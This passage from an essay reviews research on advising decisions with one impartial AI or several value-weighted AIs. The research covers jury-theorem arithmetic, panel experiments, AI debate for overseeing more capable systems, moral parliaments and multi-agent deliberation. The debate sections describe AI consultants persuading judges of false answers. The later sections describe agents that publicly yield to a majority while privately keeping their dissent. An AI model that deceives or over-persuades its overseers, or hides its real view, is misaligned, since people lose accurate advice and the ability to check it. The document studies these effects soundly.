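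Team B has a better case on Soviet military thinking. Soviet military writers did take fighting a nuclear war seriously, and the official estimates had paid too little attention to this. But planning to fight such a war is different from believing it could be won with tolerable losses. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes one defender who admits the team made mistakes but says Russian sources prove it right "on all the key issues". That goes too far, given the bomber forecast.

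The Team B exercise changed the official estimates less than its reputation suggests. The Senate committee rejected a press report that Team B had completely reversed the 1976 estimate. Garthoff considers the direct effect small, though the exercise strengthened officers in Air Force intelligence who shared Team B's views.

Moynihan suggested judging rival analysts by how well they predict and explain events. This would be easy with AI advisors. The city could record each one's forecasts of passengers, rents and bird numbers, and score them as results came in. It could use the scores to decide whose forecasts to trust, but not how much a wetland is worth.

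### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate, unlike the members of Team B, may not believe the case they are making. In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. In a typical experiment, some participants received an expert's recommendation, and others also received a critique of it. Those who saw the critique generally made better decisions. Schwenk found less support for dialectical inquiry, in which a second expert presents a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. A government might therefore get much of the benefit of rival advisors by having one AI system criticise another's recommendation.

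In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Groups discussed a problem with someone who either sincerely disagreed with them or argued the same position as a devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate really held that position, some knew that the advocate held the opposite one, and some didn't know what the advocate believed.

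The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking about the problem than any of the devil's advocates, including the one known to agree with the assigned position. Assigning the role seems to have made the dissent less effective even when the dissenter believed it. In a related experiment by Nemeth and other colleagues, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

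One likely reason is that a sincere dissenter keeps arguing despite the risk of being unpopular, so the others have to consider why. A devil's advocate can stop when the exercise is over. In government, a true opponent of a plan will also look for allies and try to block it, which a devil's advocate is unlikely to do.

The mayor knows that an AI advisor told to oppose the rail link is playing devil's advocate. She may believe she has considered the case against the link when she hasn't taken it seriously. These experiments used human dissenters, however, so they didn't test how people react to disagreeing AIs.

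Developers can reduce the problem by assigning values instead of conclusions. The prosperity advisor is told to give prosperity more weight, not to support railways, so it should recommend the housing if the passenger forecast falls far enough. When it does, the mayor learns something she wouldn't learn from a system told which side to take. It would also help if residents who really care about the wetland questioned the advisors in person, because nobody could dismiss their objections as part of an exercise.

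### Neutral budget offices

Governments have also assigned forecasting to neutral bodies. The US Congressional Budget Office, created in 1974, estimates what laws will cost and how the economy will develop. It serves both parties and makes no policy recommendations, so it is close to an impartial advisor that lets politicians weigh the values.

The office calculates that its revenue projections since the early 1980s have on average been about 1% too high for the coming budget year and about 5% too high for the sixth year. The main reason is that it can't predict when recessions will begin. This is a bias in the statistical sense, but it doesn't consistently help one party.

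Governments that make their own forecasts have a reason to be optimistic, because forecasts of high growth make their promises look affordable. In 2011, the economist Jeffrey Frankel studied official forecasts from 33 countries and found that they overstated the budget balance by an average of 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile avoided this pattern. Independent panels of experts there estimate the country's long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, and the government has to use their figures in its budget.

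Chile is only one country, and governments that accept independent forecasts may be more careful with money anyway. Independence also doesn't correct a mistake that most experts share. Britain set up its Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 partly because people distrusted the finance ministry's forecasts, but the office repeatedly overestimated productivity growth.

For the city, this is a good argument for a neutral passenger forecaster that neither the mayor nor the rail operator controls. It is a weaker argument for letting that forecaster recommend a project, since the Congressional Budget Office doesn't recommend policies to Congress.

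### Do committees decide better than individuals?

Central banks often let a committee set interest rates. The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested this arrangement in a laboratory in a 2005 study. Princeton students, first alone and then in groups of five, set the interest rate in a simulated economy to keep inflation and unemployment close to fixed targets. At some point the economy changed without warning, and the students had to detect the change from noisy data.

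The groups made better decisions than the individuals on average, and to the researchers' surprise they were no slower. They decided about as quickly when they had to be unanimous as when they used majority vote. In a later experiment, Blinder and Morgan found no evidence that groups with an appointed leader did better than groups without one.

But the students all had the same targets, so the experiments show that pooling judgements can help people interpret evidence, but not that a committee is good at settling conflicts between values. A panel of AI models with correlated errors would also gain less from pooling than a group of five students does.

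An older experiment, which George discusses, did give people different goals. Joseph Bower asked 58 committees of three Harvard business students to decide how to invest a company's money, and members shared the same goals in only some of the committees. Bower recognised that severe conflict could make agreement less likely. George pointed out that Bower had tested only majority and unanimous decisions. He suggested that a leader who listened to the debate and then decided might keep the benefits of conflict without the deadlock. The mayor is in that leader's position when she has several advisors, but an AI council is not.

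### A commission balanced between parties

The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces the rules on campaign money, has nobody to break a tie. It has six seats, and no more than three can go to one party. Most major actions, including opening an investigation, need four votes. Congress designed it this way after the Watergate scandal so that the party in power couldn't use election law against its opponents.

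Ann Ravel, a Democratic member of the Federal Election Commission, reported on its votes when she left in 2017. The commissioners had deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006, and on about 30% in cases closed in 2016. Ravel blamed her Republican colleagues, who defended their votes as honest disagreements about the law and free speech. The figures can't show which side was right.

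The rules were the same in both years, so party balance alone doesn't explain the increase. A balanced body may stop working when its members no longer agree on what the law requires. AI advisors built to hold different values would be more like the 2016 commission, at least on questions where those values conflict.

Deadlock also favours one side. When the commission splits three to three on whether to investigate, the case usually ends without a penalty, which benefits the accused. If the city required all three of its advisors to agree before it built anything, the site would stay empty, and residents who wanted no project would get their way without persuading anyone.

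## How do people decide when several AIs advise them?

A mayor who makes the final choice herself avoids deadlock, but the quality of her decision depends on how she uses the AIs' answers. The simplest method is to choose the most common answer, and an old mathematical argument supports doing this for factual questions.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. Each advisor is right with probability p, which is greater than one half, and the advisors' errors are independent. The majority of three or more advisors is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of advisors n, that chance is

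P = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority is right 83.7% of the time with five advisors and 97.4% with 21.

A majority is more reliable than a single advisor only if the theorem's conditions hold. If each advisor is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. If the advisors copy one another, adding more of them doesn't improve accuracy. The theorem also requires a question with a right answer, so it applies to passenger forecasts but perhaps not to the worth of a wetland.

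### What the mayor sees

The theorem says how often the majority is right, but a mayor who doesn't yet know the right answer sees only the votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often those votes will look divided. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisors are on each side, because even a very good panel often has one dissenter. With K advisors, and q = 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

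1 − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p) − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q)

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one advisor is wrong, and the second is the chance that at most one is right. For 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the first is 0.9¹⁹ × 2.9 = 0.39 and the second is close to zero. So the panel is visibly split 61% of the time, although its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

As a panel grows, a visible split and a correct majority both become almost certain, but at different rates. With K advisors who are each right with probability p, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly in proportion to pᴷ, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly in proportion to (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴷ. These rates are equal at p = 0.8. If the advisors are at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split, however many advisors there are. Below 80%, a split eventually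 becomes more likely, first with 32 advisors at 75% accuracy, 14 at 70% and six at 60%.

The majority is still useful below 80%. More advisors still make it more reliable, and it can be right even when the panel is split, so a mayor who took every split as a sign of failure would reject a lot of good advice.

She should still consider the size of the majority. If 14 independent advisors are each 70% accurate, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. The odds that the majority is right are (p/q)ᵈ, where p is each advisor's chance of being right, q is the chance of being wrong, and d is the number of votes by which the majority wins. An 8–6 vote is therefore exactly as reliable as a 2–0 vote, and a 3–2 vote is no more reliable than a single advisor.

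Agreement among advisors is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Three independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time all agree in 37% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. Three identical copies of one such advisor always agree, but they are still right only 70% of the time. In either case, the mayor sees three matching answers when the advisors agree. Language models often make the same mistakes, so they fall somewhere in between. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, panels with correlated errors split less often than independent panels and were unanimously wrong more often.

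They suggest using this as a test. If a panel splits less often than independent advisors of the same accuracy would, even after allowing for easy questions, its members probably share errors. The city could run this test on old forecasts with known results. It would need the results because advisors who are right 10% of the time split exactly as often as advisors who are right 90% of the time, so the split rate alone can't distinguish good advisors from bad ones.

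Sasahara and colleagues recommend telling users how much disagreement to expect and keeping a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. They did not test how people react to either measure.

### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested people's reactions to AI advice in *More Isn't Always Better*. They recruited 348 participants on a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each of them one of three prediction tasks: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants read a short profile, gave an answer, saw the AI advice and then gave a final answer.

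The advisors were small statistical models, each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of the main factors behind each prediction. To compare panel sizes, 260 of the participants were shown one, three or five advisors.

On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was about 68% with three and 64% with one. On the reoffending task, panel size made no significant difference. People with five advisors did not do significantly better than people with one on any task. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

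These gains are modest. Participants were right 64% of the time on average before seeing any advice, and would have scored 70% by always copying a single advisor. On the dating task, the typical participant scored below 70% even with three advisors.

Agreement among the advisors had a much larger effect than their number. The table shows what participants did when they initially disagreed with the majority of a three-member panel.

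| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous panel | Switched to a correct majority: one dissenter | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter made people less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. Unanimous advice raised participants' confidence, and divided advice lowered it. One participant wrote of the five-member panel that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring".

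With five advisors, participants' accuracy improved after the advice when the panel split 4–1, but didn't change significantly when it split 3–2. Tsuchiya and Baba think the close splits confused people, but there may be another reason. By the arithmetic of the jury theorem, if the advisors' errors were independent, a 4–1 majority would be right 93% of the time and a 3–2 majority only 70%. Participants therefore had little to gain from following a close vote, and it may have been sensible to ignore it.

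The researchers didn't decide which cases would divide the panel. Unanimous cases may have been easier or otherwise different, so the dissenter may not explain the whole gap in the table. The researchers did vary how the advisors were presented, giving another 88 participants three advisors with faces, names and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on how much people relied on the advice.

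People may not use disagreement if they are only shown that it exists. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with a single AI system that combined several kinds of input. Showing participants that the system's parts agreed made them follow its advice more often. Showing them that the parts disagreed didn't change their decisions, although the disagreement carried information about when the system was wrong. This may be because the display didn't explain what disagreement meant. For the mayor, "two of your three forecasters disagree with this figure" is probably less useful than "they disagree because they expect different fares".

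### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

Advisors can also answer each other's arguments. In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 for supervising systems with more knowledge than people have. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

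In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The AIs could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a single AI consultant, and 60% without any help. Judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or only read the transcript.

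The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the most convincing. When another language model was the judge, its decisions became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Persuasive skill therefore seems safer when an equally skilled opponent argues back. But the result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which it was right.

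The stories gave the judges no reason to prefer either answer in advance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about it. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant.

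Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right after a debate.

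### Is the consultant a fair stand-in for an impartial advisor?

The consultant in these experiments was not impartial, so the apparent advantage of two advisors over one may not hold when the one is impartial. The researchers assigned the consultant a side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the experiments showing an advantage for debate used this arrangement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the random assignment as a handicap because it forces the consultant to argue for falsehoods.

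Rahman and colleagues report accuracy separately for sessions in which the consultant was right and sessions in which it was wrong. Combining their figures gives the following comparison, which shows how large the handicap is.

| Session | Judges' final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 70% |
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 37% |

If a consultant argued for the right answer a fraction h of the time, and judges reacted to it as they did in the experiment, the judges' accuracy would be 0.84h + 0.37(1 − h). This exceeds the 70% they achieved with debate when h is above about 0.7. The threshold would be the same if judges always believed the consultant, because their accuracy would then equal h.

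On questions like these, a single honest advisor that was right more than 70% of the time would probably have served the judges better than a debate. Debate is more valuable when the mayor can't tell whether her advisor is honest, which is also when the theory of competing advisors recommends having rivals. About half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when a wrong consultant contradicted them.

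### The newest debate results

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 human participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). The researchers had about half the judges start with a false general belief about their subject.

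Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so part of the gap between the two groups' gains may reflect its greater room for improvement. Judges had only two answers to choose from, so even 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The consultant, like the earlier ones, argued for the wrong answer half the time.

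Combining the votes of several judges who had read a debate helped more, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more confident judges more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when judges discussed the debate, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% just before the discussion to 62.2% after it. A cabinet that hears two AIs argue about passenger numbers might therefore benefit from voting by secret ballot before its members discuss the debate.

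Other AI models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. A mayor who asked another AI to judge the debate for her could lose the benefit.

The advisors may not need to be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested pairs of AIs that had reached different answers on their own, rather than being assigned opposing sides. The pairs either debated or worked together to find out why they disagreed. Judges did better with cooperation in 10 of 12 conditions. Weaker judges benefited most from cooperation, while debate worked better for stronger ones. The judges appear to have been AI models, so the result may not hold for people.

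Assigning sides has another drawback. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when they argue in line with their own beliefs, so three copies of one model may not be equally persuasive advocates. If the model's training inclines it towards housing, the equality advisor may make a better case than the environment advisor, and the mayor could mistake more persuasive argument for stronger evidence.

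### Advisors with different values

These experiments all used questions with right answers. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied dilemmas in which people's values matter, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They had 121 people in Britain and the United States complete a standard values questionnaire, then showed each person eight dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors.

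The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which of two competing values a participant ranked higher, and which decision that value favoured. One advisor recommended that decision and cited the participant's own value. Another recommended the same decision but cited the competing value. The third cited the participant's value but recommended the opposite decision. For example, it might tell someone who cared most about family to take the promotion because the money would support the children.

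Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

| Advisor's recommendation | Advisor's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite decision | Participant's value | 40% |
| Favoured decision | Participant's value | 31% |
| Favoured decision | Competing value | 29% |

The most popular advisor shared people's values but disagreed with the decision those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want alternatives based on what they care about. If so, that would support using several advisors, because people wouldn't just pick the one that agrees with them.

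But a simpler explanation is that the two advisors recommending the favoured decision may have divided their supporters, as two similar candidates do in an election. Together they received 60% of the choices. One cited the participant's own value and the other didn't, but the difference in how often they were chosen was not statistically significant, so people may have chosen the advisor whose decision they liked and paid little attention to its reasons. The researchers also wrote replies that recommended the opposite decision for the competing value, and showing these as a fourth advisor would have helped test this explanation. They inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the other one.

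Preferences changed when participants imagined using the advisors for new tasks, such as screening job applicants or replying to a hostile comment. The advisor that matched both the decision and the reasons gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that matched only the reasons, but no advisor was then clearly the favourite. Participants could also reject all three advisors, and did so 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

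People who ranked one value far above the competing value were more reluctant to use any of the advisors. They refused help with drafting 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those whose values were most evenly balanced. A mayor with strong convictions might therefore be the least interested in AI advice, whether from one system or several.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* reports a larger experiment that directly compared several agents with a single AI. In it, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, they discussed the budget with four AI agents that played people with different backgrounds. In another, an agent interviewed them and represented them in such a discussion. In the last, a single AI interviewed them, read mock interviews with four simulated people and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction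 was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also rated the single AI's procedure as the least fair.

This is evidence that people like having their views argued for, but not that it gets them better budgets. The agents also wrote the budget with a separate drafting system, so participants were judging a council rather than choosing among several advisors' recommendations.

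### The missing experiment

The studies of multiple advisors therefore tested different things, and only some of them varied the advisors' values.

| Study | How the AIs differed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Errors | Accuracy |
| Khan and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues | Assigned answer to a factual question | Accuracy |
| Park and colleagues | Values cited and decision recommended | Choice of advisor |
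| *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* | People and priorities represented | Satisfaction and perceived fairness |

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also varied the AI's values, but gave each participant at most one advisor. Some Americans talked to a utilitarian model, some talked to a deontological one, which judges actions by moral rules rather than by their results, and some didn't talk to a model. The researchers then measured participants' moral inclinations and views on policies such as gun control.

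None of these studies tested whether people decide better with one impartial advisor or with several that weight values differently. An experiment could test this using the city's building site. Participants would first say how much weight they give to prosperity, equality and the environment. One group would then receive a single recommendation based on equal weights, a second would receive one system's account of the case for each project, and a third would hear from three advisors with different weightings. All the advisors would use the same model and files.

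The right choice would depend on each participant's weights. Someone who gives prosperity a weight of 0.5 and the other values 0.25 each should score the rail link at 6.5, the housing at 6.0 and the park at 3.75, and so choose the link. The researchers could also deliberately include a mistake in the forecasts. If the link's true prosperity score is 7 instead of 10, its total falls to 5.0 and this person should choose the housing. The experiment would then show which arrangement helps people follow their own values and which helps them notice a bad forecast.

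Participants would have to state their weights again at the end, because hearing somebody defend the wetland might change how much they care about it. If it does, a choice that doesn't fit their original weights would not be a mistake.

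## What happens when AI councils settle the matter among themselves?

A mayor who would rather not weigh several AIs' answers could ask them for one joint answer. The best-known plan for such a council comes from philosophy, where the debate takes place in one person's head. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006.

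### The moral parliament

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates. Each theory's share of the seats equals the person's credence in it, which is how likely they think it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. She would order the pie if she followed the most likely theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible (50%). Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates put first but none strongly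 opposes.

Newberry and Ord favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer a small group something for its votes. But a lottery can pick an option that almost nobody wants. They therefore have the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins.

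### One decision under three rules

Suppose a council of ten AI agents must choose a route for a city's rail link. Seven prioritize prosperity and three prioritize the environment. The direct route would destroy a wetland, and a detour would save most of it at a small cost.

| Option | Value to each prosperity agent | Value to each environment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 0 |
| Detour | 9 | 8 |
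| No link | 0 | 10 |

Under majority voting, the direct route wins by seven votes to three. With the detour, the prosperity agents would lose one point and the environment agents would gain eight, but the majority doesn't need to bargain.

If every agent voted for its favourite under proportional chances, the direct route would have a 70% chance of being chosen and no link would have a 30% chance. That lottery is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to each prosperity agent and 0.3 × 10 = 3 to each environment agent. The detour is worth 9 and 8 to them respectively, so all ten agents have a reason to vote for it.

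Nash bargaining doesn't need a vote. Each side works out what it would get if the talks failed. Among the options that give both sides at least that much, the council picks the one with the highest product of the two sides' gains over that fallback. If failed talks lead to the lottery, the detour wins, with gains of 2 and 5 and a product of 10. If they lead to a majority vote, the prosperity agents can count on 10 and will concede nothing. If the city builds nothing when talks fail, the environment agents can count on 10 and will block every route. The minority's protection therefore depends on what happens when the talks fail, which somebody has to decide beforehand.

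Proportional chances also protects a minority less well when no good compromise exists. If the detour cost so much that the prosperity agents valued it at only 1, no deal would leave both sides better off than the lottery. A real lottery would still give the environment agents their 30% chance, but under Newberry and Ord's final rule the direct route would win outright, as it does under majority voting.

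A minority that cares strongly about one decision can also trade its votes on another. Suppose the council must also choose a bus operator, and the environment agents barely care which one. Under majority voting, they have nothing to offer, because the prosperity agents win both votes anyway. Under proportional chances, their three votes would raise the prosperity agents' chance of getting their preferred operator from 70% to 100%, and the prosperity agents may concede something on the wetland in return.

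Some decisions don't need a winner. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to one's credence in each theory. A city could divide a conservation budget this way, but it couldn't divide a building site.

### Who sets the agenda and the seats?

Whoever sets a parliament's agenda can influence its decisions. Three theories with equal credence can produce the same voting cycle as the city's three advisors. Newberry and Ord accept that this is a major defect. Deciding questions one at a time also prevents delegates from trading votes across questions, so they may reach a series of decisions that they all like less than another available series. Bundling every decision would solve this, but nobody could work out the result, so Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about how much to include. In the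 city, an official who moved the bus contract to next month's agenda would take away the environment agents' bargaining chip.

A second worry is that the result may depend on how people divide theories into delegates. Newberry and Ord reply that if 90 utilitarian delegates all want the same thing, it makes no difference whether they represent one theory or ten versions of it. That is true when seats are allocated in proportion to credence. But if a government gave each advisor one seat, replacing the environment advisor with a wetlands advisor and a climate advisor would raise the environment's share from a third to a half. Nash bargaining has the same weakness if every delegation counts equally, because two environment delegations would count the environment's gain twice in the product. Allocating seats by credence avoids this, but a city has no credences of its own, so somebody would have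 to decide whose to use.

The switch from a lottery to an ordinary vote is also harder to arrange with real agents. Newberry and Ord can assume that imaginary delegates don't know about it, but they admit that real parliamentarians would notice. Their paper may be in a language model's training data, and a majority that knew about the switch would have no reason to compromise.

### Automated Parliaments

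In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a version of the moral parliament for language models. Its delegates represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer from the delegate's point of view, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1.

Each answer passes from one modifier to the next until every modifier has edited every answer except its own delegate's. In one example, twenty people on a desert island have little food. The utilitarian's draft divides the food according to how much each person can contribute to the group. The virtue ethicist adds that people should donate any extra food, and the deontologist makes this a moral obligation. All three evaluators then score the finished answers. The scores are weighted by the credence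 in each theory, and the answer with the highest total wins. Because this last step is a weighted sum, a single advisor with the same weights would pick the same answer from the list. Any advantage of the parliament would have to come from the editing.

The paper reports that the parliament reduced "loss", a measure of error, by 57.3%. This figure measures how closely the chatbots' scores matched human-chosen ones, not the effect of the editing. The researchers showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers, each with three human-chosen scores, one per theory. The chatbots then scored 20 more answers under all three theories. For comparison, they also gave each answer a single score without seeing the examples. The loss was the sum of the squared differences from the human-chosen scores. It was 35.2% lower for Claude, 72.3% lower for Bard and 64.3% lower for ChatGPT, an average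 of 57.3%.

The comparison was lopsided and showed mainly that three scores fit three targets better than one score does. One of the 40 examples is the statement that lying to prevent harm is acceptable, which has target scores of 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. No single score can match all three, and even the best one, 0.43, has a loss of 0.53. The delegates in the test did not edit answers, bargain or vote.

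### How discussion shifts moral judgements

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when models deliberate. GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to do things such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Each model did this either alone or in a group of two or three copies of itself. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to agree, and each copy then gave a final rating in private.

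The groups rated harmful actions for the greater good as more acceptable than the same models did alone. Overall, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4 (0.31 on a log-odds scale). For dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, it multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (0.59). Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas with less direct harm, such as flipping a switch. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, at 5.2 times the odds (1.65), and smallest for GPT-4.1, at 1.8 times (0.57), where it was significant only in groups of three.

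Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they become more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models shifted for different reasons, with some becoming more willing to break moral rules and others more impartial between strangers and friends.

The members of each group were identical, so the shift can't have come from combining different opinions. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a coherent council acts like one advisor with some set of weights, but not that those weights will be the average of the members' initial views. A council might recommend demolishing occupied homes for the rail link even if none of its members would have recommended it alone.

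### Giving way to the majority

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people who heard everyone else give the same wrong answer went along with it about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Language models also give way to one another, and how often depends on the rules of the discussion.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was at fault in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. In one format, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

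When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist. For each model that had already given a verdict in that round, GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same one rose by a factor of 9.2, while Gemini's rose by a factor of 5.2 and Claude's hardly rose at all. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Whoever sets the speaking order can therefore influence the verdict, at least with these models, which are now old.

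An agent that gives way may not have changed its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that agents which yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out when this silence does lasting damage. Suppose nearly every agent in a team is wrong. An agent with the right answer hides it with probability c, and if it does, it privately adopts the majority's answer with probability a. Agents that speak openly may reconsider when they see disagreement, and γ is the rate at which this moves them towards the right answer, minus the rate at which it moves them away. In each round, the share of agents with the right answer is multiplied by

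1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The share of agents with the right answer grows only if c, the rate at which agents hide their dissent, is below γ / (γ + a). With the paper's illustrative values of 0.5 for a and 0.6 for γ, a few agents with the right answer can win over the team if agents hide their dissent less than about 55% of the time. Above that rate, the error persists.

The researchers tested nine language models on tasks in which each agent had a private clue and the team had to pool its clues to find the answer. Teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their threshold. Instructions to answer honestly increased the gain, and instructions to value cohesion reduced it. Models that reasoned before answering hid their dissent less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only the evidence that supported their own answer. The main pattern also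 appeared in two of three other sets of tasks.

### Do the members keep their differences?

On questions of value, the danger is that council members stop representing the values they were there to represent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study of the Reddit disputes found that the values two models cited became 30% to 60% more alike when the models came to agree on a verdict, but only 6% to 17% more alike when they never agreed.

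*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on value weightings directly. Three agents played a clinic's intake worker, doctor and scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers described the clinic in three different conditions and, in a fourth test, gave no description. Before any discussion, each agent gave its own role's main concern more relative weight than the others did in all four tests, for 12 clear differences in total. The table shows what remained after three rounds of discussion.

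| Procedure | Difference kept | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agents exchange scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| A formula moves scores towards the average | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The formula's result is expected, because it preserves the order of the agents' scores by design. More surprisingly, the agents who talked didn't always end up agreeing. When the clinic was running late, their weights were about twice as far apart after the discussion as before it, but the differences no longer matched their roles. A mayor who sees a divided council therefore can't assume that the environment agent is still defending the environment. All three agents used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and larger ones may keep to their roles better.

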